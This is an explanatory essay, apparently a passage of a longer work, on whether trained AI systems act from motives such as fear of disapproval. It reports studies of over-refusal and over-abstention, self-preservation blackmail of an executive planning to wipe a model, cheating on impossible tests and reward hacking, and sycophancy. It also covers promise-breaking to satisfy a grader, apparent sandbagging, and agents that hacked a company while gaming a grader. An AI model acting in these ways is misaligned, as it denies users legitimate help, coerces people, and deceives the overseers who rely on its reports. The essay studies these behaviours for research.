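Over-refusal means refusing a harmless request. For example, a model might refuse to explain how to "kill" a frozen computer program. Refusing could be the best policy under the rewards used in training, even though it looks timid. Suppose a model scores 1 for helping with a harmless request, −10 for helping with a harmful one and 0 for refusing. These are the same scores as in the falling-block game with the larger penalty, so refusing is better whenever the chance of harm is above 1/11, or about 9 per cent. A model following this policy would refuse every request with a 15 per cent chance of being harmful, even though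 85 per cent of those requests are harmless.

A model might also refuse out of habit because the word "kill" often came before refusals in its training. Rephrasing the request as "close a frozen program" would help to separate these explanations. A refusal triggered by the word should disappear, while a policy based on the chance of harm should give the same response to both versions if the model understands them. Alternatively, the model might imitate cautious professionals or work to protect people. If it works to protect people, we might expect it to warn them about dangers even when nobody has asked for anything it could refuse.

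Moon's experiment measured excessive declining, though with factual questions rather than requests that seemed dangerous. At a threshold of 0.5, the models with the "I abstain" line answered only 7 per cent of questions. Moon also asked each model whether its own answers were true, and used questions with known answers to convert these judgements into probabilities. If the models had answered whenever this probability was above 0.5, they would have answered 46 per cent of the questions, and 71 per cent of those answers would have been correct. The models therefore had information that could have justified many more answers. Since permission to decline was enough to cause much of the declining, this excess isn't good evidence of fear.

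### Distress after repeated rejection

Some models write as though criticism upsets them. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) gave nine models tasks and rejected their answers several times. Many of the tasks were number puzzles with no solution, and a typical rejection was "No, that's not right. Try again." Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, rated the responses for frustration from 0 to 10. GPT-5-mini re-rated 260 of the responses, and 78 per cent of its ratings were within one point of the originals.

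More than 70 per cent of Gemma 3 27B's eight-attempt conversations were rated 5 or higher, and its average rating rose from 1.5 on the first attempt to 5.5 on the eighth. One response read, "I am clearly failing spectacularly at this problem," and others became incoherent, with capital letters and rows of sad faces. Gemini models also criticised themselves harshly but stayed coherent. For every model outside the Gemma and Gemini families, less than 1 per cent of responses were rated 5 or higher.

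These ratings measure what the models wrote, and a model can write that it is frustrated without being frustrated. It may be imitating people, who often express frustration when others keep rejecting their work. To find out where the tendency came from, Soligo and colleagues had base models and their assistant-trained versions continue the same partly written responses. The base models of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo showed broadly similar levels of frustration, so they had probably all learned such language from human text. Assistant training then increased it in Gemma and reduced it in the other two. The researchers didn't have access to the details of Gemma's training, so they couldn't determine whether penalties or something else caused the increase.

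Reassuring Gemma in the prompt lowered its average rating in three-attempt conversations from 4.3 to 2, but 10.5 per cent of responses still reached 5. Training the model to imitate 650 calm responses didn't help. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one response over another, worked with only 280 pairs of calm and frustrated responses to number puzzles. It cut the share of responses rated 5 or higher from 35 to 0.3 per cent across all the tests, including those that had nothing to do with numbers. The model did as well as before on tests of mathematics, science and reasoning. However, when the researchers started it off in the middle of an extreme outburst, 38 per cent of its continuations were still highly frustrated.

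This training might have taught Gemma to hide its frustration, so Soligo and colleagues also looked inside the model. They measured how strongly its internal activity favoured about 1,200 emotion words, compared with ordinary conversations. In the original model, the signals for negative emotions were elevated even before Gemma wrote anything emotional. After the training they were much weaker, including when the model processed the old frustrated responses. The training worked only if it changed the network's middle layers. Changing just the last 20 or so layers did little, which suggests that the training altered more than the final choice of words.

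This doesn't show that an internal state caused the outbursts, because the training changed the internal activity and the writing together. Activity that makes emotion words more likely may also just reflect a prediction that emotional text is coming.

We can also learn little about avoidance from the experiment, because the rejections followed a script and nothing the model wrote could prevent the next one. Most of the distressed responses contained self-criticism and further attempts at the puzzle. In one exception, Gemini Flash wrote that it would stop responding to messages such as "Wrong" or "Incorrect". This looks more like avoidance, but a model imitating an exasperated person might write the same thing, and stopping is also reasonable when the feedback contains no useful information. A stronger test would let the model end the conversation at any time and compare how often it did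 so in conversations with rejections and in equally long ones without them.

### Emotion concepts inside a model

Changing a model's internal activity directly can show whether that activity affects what the model does. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) did this at Anthropic with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They had the model write short stories about characters who felt one of 171 emotions, and averaged its internal activity over the stories for each emotion. They then subtracted the average for all the emotions from each emotion's average, which left a pattern called an emotion vector. They could then steer the model by adding a vector to its activity, or subtracting one, while it worked.

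In one experiment, the model chose between pairs of activities, such as formatting tables or being trusted with something important. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity made it more likely to choose that activity, and adding the "hostile" vector made it less likely. Across 35 vectors, the size of this effect closely matched how strongly each emotion was already associated with the model's preferences.

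Another experiment used programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. The model could admit this or cheat, for example by writing code that recognised the test cases. In one case that the researchers examined closely, the "desperate" vector became more active as the model's attempts failed, and less active once a cheat had passed the tests. Across seven tasks, the model cheated about 5 per cent of the time when steered strongly away from "desperate" and about 70 per cent of the time when steered strongly towards it. On one task, the model cheated in 30 per cent of runs without steering, in every run with moderate steering towards "desperate", and in none with moderate steering away from it.

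This is good evidence that an internal representation of an emotion can cause behaviour. The drop below the unsteered rate also suggests that the representation contributes to the behaviour without steering. The representation affected the model's behaviour even when the model's writing showed no sign of desperation, so we can't rely on what a model writes to reveal such influences.

The results give less support to the claim that models only avoid disapproval. The model could take a null action by stopping and reporting that the tests were impossible, but "desperate" steering made it less likely to do so. The fall in activity after the tests passed resembles an animal's relief after escaping a shock, but we would expect the same pattern in a system with the positive goal of passing the tests.

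Unpleasant emotions also differed in their effects. In another scenario, the model was an email assistant that learned that a company executive planned to wipe it and was having an affair. Moderate steering towards "desperate" led the model to blackmail the executive in 72 per cent of runs, and moderate steering away from "desperate" reduced this to zero. But steering towards "sad" made blackmail less likely, as did steering towards "happy". Steering away from "nervous" made blackmail more likely, and the model expressed fewer moral reservations. We therefore can't predict how an emotion will affect the model's behaviour just from whether it is pleasant or unpleasant.

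Sofroniew and colleagues stress that their results don't show that the model feels anything. The vectors represent the emotions of characters in stories as well as those of the assistant, and the researchers found no evidence of activity that persists throughout a conversation, as a mood would. Adding the "desperate" vector might make the model write what a desperate character would do, which in many stories includes cheating and blackmail. The vector would then still be a cause of the behaviour, but it would not have to be the model's own aversion to failure.

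### Agreeing with the user

The same method offers some evidence about whether models are sycophantic because they fear disapproval. If they are, we might expect the "afraid" vector to make them more sycophantic. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the vector's effect on sycophancy was mixed and depended on the steering strength, and that it also made the model harsher. The "happy", "loving" and "calm" vectors consistently increased sycophancy, and subtracting them made the model less sycophantic but harsher.

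For example, one test message came from a user who believed their paintings predicted the future. Without steering, the model politely suggested that the user was noticing coincidences. With the "loving" vector added, it called the user's ability a gift and encouraged them to paint hopeful scenes.

These results fit an attempt to comfort the user better than they fit fear. But fear in general isn't the same as fear of disapproval. The model also rarely showed extreme sycophancy without steering, so other models might agree with users for other reasons. They might imitate polite people, or have a habit of agreeing because people rated agreeable answers more highly during training. When people choose the better of two answers, approving of one also means disapproving of the other, so we can't tell from those ratings whether a model learned to seek approval or to avoid disapproval.

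Researchers could let a model choose between agreeing with a user's mistaken claim and giving a neutral reply that the user would also accept. Unlike a model that only avoids disapproval, one that seeks approval has a reason to prefer agreement. The user could also ask for objections and complain whenever the model agreed. If the model still kept agreeing, habit would explain this better than either motive.

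## How far a motive can be read from trained behaviour

The doubts about why a model agrees with its user apply to any behaviour, and the theory of inverse reinforcement learning helps show how far they extend. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with a policy and looks for rewards that would explain it, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning looks for a policy given the rewards.

### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

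In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell described the many rewards that would make an observed policy the best one. These always include a reward that is the same everywhere, because every policy is equally good under it (Amin and Singh, *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2016). Ng and Russell suggested picking the rewards under which the observed policy most clearly outperforms the alternatives. This gives an answer, but it relies on a criterion that the researcher chose rather than inferred from the agent's behaviour.

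We can rule out more candidates for an agent's own rewards by watching it in more situations. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) considers tasks that add different known rewards to the agent's own. Two candidates lead to the same best policies in every such task only if they differ by a constant.

For example, we could offer the paused player a payment for dropping the fatal piece. If it accepts any payment above 1 and refuses any below, it values pausing 1 more than losing. But it might value losing at −1 and pausing at 0, or losing at 0 and pausing at 1. The payments measure how strongly it prefers pausing, but don't show whether losing is bad or pausing is good. To determine that, we would need a zero point from somewhere else, such as the one in Jeffrey's theory.

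This ambiguity often doesn't matter. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that all the plausible rewards may lead to the same outcome in a given application. Either description is enough to predict what the player will do on this full board, but the motive matters when the situation changes.

These results mostly assume that the agent does what is best by its own rewards. Trained systems often don't, as with the programs that stood still in Pitfall. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops this assumption. It describes an agent by its rewards and its "planner", the rule that turns rewards into behaviour, mistakes included. Any rewards can then fit any behaviour, because some planner produces that behaviour whatever the rewards are.

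Here are four descriptions that fit a player who pauses on a full board:

| Description | Value of pausing | Value of losing | How the player chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hates losing | 0 | −1 | Takes the option with the higher value |
| Likes the present state | 1 | 0 | Takes the option with the higher value |
| Has a habit of pausing | 0 | 0 | Pauses whatever the values are |
| Loves losing but chooses badly | 0 | 1 | Takes the option with the lower value |

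Watching the player on an empty board could distinguish some of these descriptions from each other, but no situation can distinguish the first from the last, because reversing both the values and the way of choosing leaves every choice the same.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that we can't reject the last description as needlessly complicated, even though it sounds absurd. They measure the complexity of a description by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. In any reasonable programming language, the double reversal takes only a few extra instructions, so the first and last descriptions are about equally simple.

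Some of the simplest descriptions of an agent tell us almost nothing, such as that it has no preferences and just does what it does, which is close to describing a habit. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, without a formal proof, that a description people would find reasonable is more complicated, because it must record the agent's particular biases. If we prefer simpler descriptions, we could therefore attribute behaviour to habit even when the agent has a motive.

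People still infer each other's motives and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation. We make one of these assumptions when we say that a player has an aversion to losing, because we never consider that it might love losing and choose badly. The assumption settles whether the motive is for or against losing, but not whether the player has a motive at all.

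Their result also treats the agent's behaviour as the only evidence, but we can look at how a trained program produces its behaviour. Habit is the better description if we find a table of board patterns, and aversion is better if we find a prediction of losing that changes which button the program presses. Even then, we need some assumptions to decide which numbers inside the program count as predictions.

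### Whether a trained system aims at its rewards

Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that we can't conclude that a trained program seeks certain rewards and avoids certain penalties just because we know they shaped it.

His example is a person who enjoys pizza with friends. The reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as "the pizza shop is nearby". Most of those thoughts were about pizza and friends, so the person comes to value these more than reward itself. Similarly, someone might train a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. This strengthens whatever made the robot notice rubbish and pick it up. If the robot later discovers what the button does, it may still have no motive to press the button.

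Turner argues that training can select systems that get a lot of reward without producing systems that aim at reward, because it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If a program is rewarded for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training also favours programs that head for red objects. He adds that evolution selected animals for passing on their genes without making this their aim.

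The same reasoning applies to penalties. A penalty for losing weakens whatever behaviour led to the loss, such as dropping pieces on the highest column. The player may learn only to drop pieces elsewhere. It may also learn an aversion to losing, which is different from an aversion to the penalty. A player that understands that losses no longer affect its score still has a reason to pause the game if it is averse to losing, but not if it is averse only to the penalty.

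Turner limited his argument to methods that adjust a policy directly, without a model that predicts the consequences of actions. Critics reply that more capable systems will plan ahead, and that a planner can aim at reward. Murphy's program, for example, chose by comparing how much possible futures raised its objectives. If a planner changes its plan because it predicts a penalty, we can reasonably say that it is avoiding the penalty.

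A planner's aim depends on what its predictions represent. If it has learned that a full board brings a reward of −1, it will avoid full boards. Switching off the scoring would also avoid the penalty, but the planner will consider this only if it can predict how doing so would affect its rewards.

### What reward hacking shows

Language models sometimes get high scores in ways their designers didn't intend, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a model might mark difficult tests to be skipped so that its code seems to pass. Such behaviour looks like strong evidence that the model aims at reward.

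Turner answers that finding an unintended solution is different from valuing the reward. A model can learn to skip tests because skipping them worked in training, without reasoning about a score. Even if it writes "to get higher reward, I should do this", it may just mean "to do well", or it may be imitating what people write about AI or using reward as a means to something else. Turner's claim concerns systems that value reward for its own sake.

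Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* distinguishes a learned routine, such as writing in the expected answers to faulty tests, from a motive that concerns reward or being selected. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) sets out conditions under which controlling the measurement earns more reward than doing the task. For example, if a model grades its own answers and gets a point for every "correct", the best policy is to mark everything correct. Training could produce that habit even if the model had no representation of what the marks were for.

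Turner's original essay left open what would happen if training started from a language model. Such a model has already been trained on text about rewards, so it could have thoughts about them that further training could strengthen. Turner has since said he considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, partly for this reason, though he still doesn't expect ordinary training to produce it spontaneously.

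### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Researchers can test whether a model aims at reward by changing what it believes will be rewarded. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this by changing models' beliefs about the grader, the automated process that scores a model's answers. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that these beliefs affect its behaviour.

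Researchers trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of computer code and users preferred another. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The documents never described how models behaved, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate.

The documents had to give the grader and the users opposite preferences. If they had mentioned only the grader, a model might have adopted the style to please users, assuming they wanted it too. The researchers measured how much more often a model used a style when the grader preferred it than when users did. If a model used the style 80 per cent of the time in the first case and 30 per cent in the second, the gap would be 50 percentage points.

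Researchers checked the method on three models they had trained, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. It usually identified the right party, except with the model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests.

They then examined four checkpoints (copies saved at different stages) from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the checkpoints sided with the grader more strongly as training went on. Their choices between users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law changed much less.

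In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed for its task. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set swapped these preferences. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
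| Early checkpoint | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late checkpoint | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

When the late checkpoint believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it usually kept its promise, even though this meant leaving the task unfinished. A fixed habit of finishing tasks at any cost can't explain that behaviour. The case resembles Turner's test of whether a system chooses reward over completing its task. The researchers found a similar pattern in a test that pressured the model to falsify reports.

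Højmark and colleagues also found that training two other models to hack their rewards made them more sensitive to the grader. For one coding style, the average gap rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the work, they stress that neither reward hacking nor reward-seeking implies the other.

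This is good evidence that beliefs about reward can guide a trained model, at least in these tasks, but it doesn't show why the model cares about the grader. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* (2026), a follow-up from the same team, says the results fit either a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake or one that wants approval as a means to something else. The team thinks the first is more likely in current models. To tell the two apart, it suggests changing a model's beliefs about whether the grader has any power over the model's other aims.

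The experiment also can't show whether the models were seeking high scores or avoiding low ones, because with only two options both motives lead to the same choice. A third option could distinguish the two motives. Suppose the documents describe one style that the grader rewards, one that it ignores and one that it penalises, and users prefer the style that it ignores. A model that only avoids penalties can use the style users prefer without risk, while a model that seeks reward has a reason to use the rewarded style instead.

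In other work, the team trained Kimi K2.5 to believe that it would lose abilities if it scored too well on a test, to see whether it would do badly on purpose. Sometimes it scored badly, but the explanation in its written reasoning was that it had already lost the abilities and wasn't clever enough to do well. Anyone who saw only the low scores could have mistaken them for an attempt to avoid the threatened loss.

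### Whether naming a motive explains the behaviour

Even when a motive fits the evidence, naming it may not explain much. Murayama and Jach (2025), in *A critique of motivation constructs to explain higher-order behavior*, raise this problem for human psychology. People will study for years, and monkeys will work at puzzles, without any obvious reward. Some psychologists attribute such behaviour to a "need for competence". Murayama and Jach object that this treats the need as a black box, leaving unexplained what it consists of and how it produces the behaviour. The attribution can seem so complete that researchers stop looking for the underlying mechanism.

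They don't think such explanations are circular. Someone who proposes a need for competence after watching people solve puzzles can predict that they will also explore new places. Similarly, if we attribute a program's pause to an aversion to losing, we can predict that the program will quit to the menu when we remove the pause button. That prediction goes beyond a description of the pause, but it doesn't explain how the program detects a coming loss or finds the menu.

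Murayama and Jach argue that showing a difference between two measures of motive doesn't establish what either one measures. For example, a questionnaire about one motive may predict exam results better than a questionnaire about a similar one. A defender might take this as evidence that researchers can distinguish the motives, but Murayama and Jach answer that it shows only that the questionnaires measure different things. We would have the same difficulty if we scored a language model separately for "fear of disapproval" and "desire for approval".

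*Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models' reports of their motivation with their performance, the effort they show and the tasks they choose. If a model's reports predicted its choices, they would be useful in the way a need for competence is, but we still would not know what produced the reports or the choices.

Murayama and Jach suggest that underlying mental processes cause behaviour, and that people describe the regularities they notice in behaviour and experience as motives. They propose that we stop treating such motives as the original causes of behaviour. To explain the behaviour, we have to describe the underlying processes.

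It is easier to judge whether a motive explains behaviour in a game-playing program than in a person. Suppose the program predicts a return for each button and presses the one with the highest prediction. Its prediction of −1 for dropping the piece then explains why it pauses the game, and "aversion to losing" is a convenient name for what it does. If the program is only a table listing a button for each board, the same name fits its behaviour on some boards but will mislead us about others.

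Their criticism is mainly about broad human motives, especially the idea that a motive supplies the energy to act. Programs don't raise that problem in the same way. A game-playing program has to output something at every step, even if that output is a pause. We therefore don't need a motive to explain why it acts at all, but we may need one to explain which action it chooses.

### Tests that could separate the explanations

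The player would be expected to pause under either aversion or habit. Suppose we consider the two equally likely and then disable the pause button. If the player has an 80 per cent chance of quitting to the menu under aversion and a 5 per cent chance under habit, seeing it quit makes aversion 16 times as likely as habit. If those are the only two possibilities, aversion is then about 94 per cent likely. The table gives predictions for five such tests, assuming that the habit is tied to the appearance of the board and that the positive goal is to complete rows.

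| Test | Avoidance of losing | Goal of completing rows | Habit of pausing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the threat, so that a full board no longer ends the game | Has no further reason to pause | Plays | Pauses as before |
| Disable the pause button, or make pausing costly | Finds another way to delay the loss | Makes the move most likely to complete a row | Presses the pause button anyway, or the next button in its order |
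| Offer a completed row at a small cost, or a free pause, with no risk of losing | Has no reason to pay | Pays, if the row is worth the cost | Does whatever it usually does on such a board |
| Change the shapes of the pieces | Still escapes losing, by various means | Still completes rows, by new methods | Fails if the board looks unfamiliar |
| Weaken the internal signal that predicts a loss | Stops pausing | Still tries to complete rows, perhaps less carefully | Pauses as before |

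Psychologists have often removed the threat in experiments with animals. If an animal keeps up its avoidance, as Solomon's dogs did, this is weak evidence about its motive unless the animal can find out that the threat has gone. Cancelling the penalty has no effect on a program that has finished training, because the program no longer receives rewards. To test its motive, we have to change the game itself or change what the system believes, as Højmark and colleagues did with beliefs about the grader's preferences.

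Engineers have often penalised inaction, as with the simulated skeleton that stood still, but then retrained the programs. We therefore learn what the new rewards favoured, not what motivated the old behaviour. To test the motive, we need to change the options of a program that has already learned to stall and watch what it does before it can learn anything new. Moon's experiment made a similar change in reverse by giving language models explicit permission to abstain.

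A system's choice between a good outcome that involves penalties and a neutral one that doesn't is evidence of its motive only if the system has learned about the good outcome. The Pitfall programs that stood still had probably never found any treasure, so their behaviour may not show that they only avoided penalties. Programs strongly motivated to collect treasure might have done the same.

Researchers have changed the surroundings of several trained programs. Højmark and colleagues cite a program that was rewarded for collecting a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. The program learned to run right instead of seeking the coin. This rules out the goal that the reward suggested, but the program might have had a habit of running right or the goal of reaching the end of the level. A level that ended on the left could help separate these two explanations.

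Some researchers have also altered the internal states of language models, as in the experiments with emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Højmark and colleagues describe another example, in which Anthropic weakened Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader. This changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. But a model that sought the grader's approval and one that avoided its disapproval would both need such a representation. To tell them apart, researchers would have to find separate signals for expected success and expected failure, and alter one at a time.

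Investigators of real incidents often have to infer motives without such tests. For example, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the research nonprofit METR, examined how OpenAI's agents came to hack the AI company Hugging Face. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), METR linked the attack to the agents' efforts to trick an automated grader, but relied heavily on one of the models involved to read the records.
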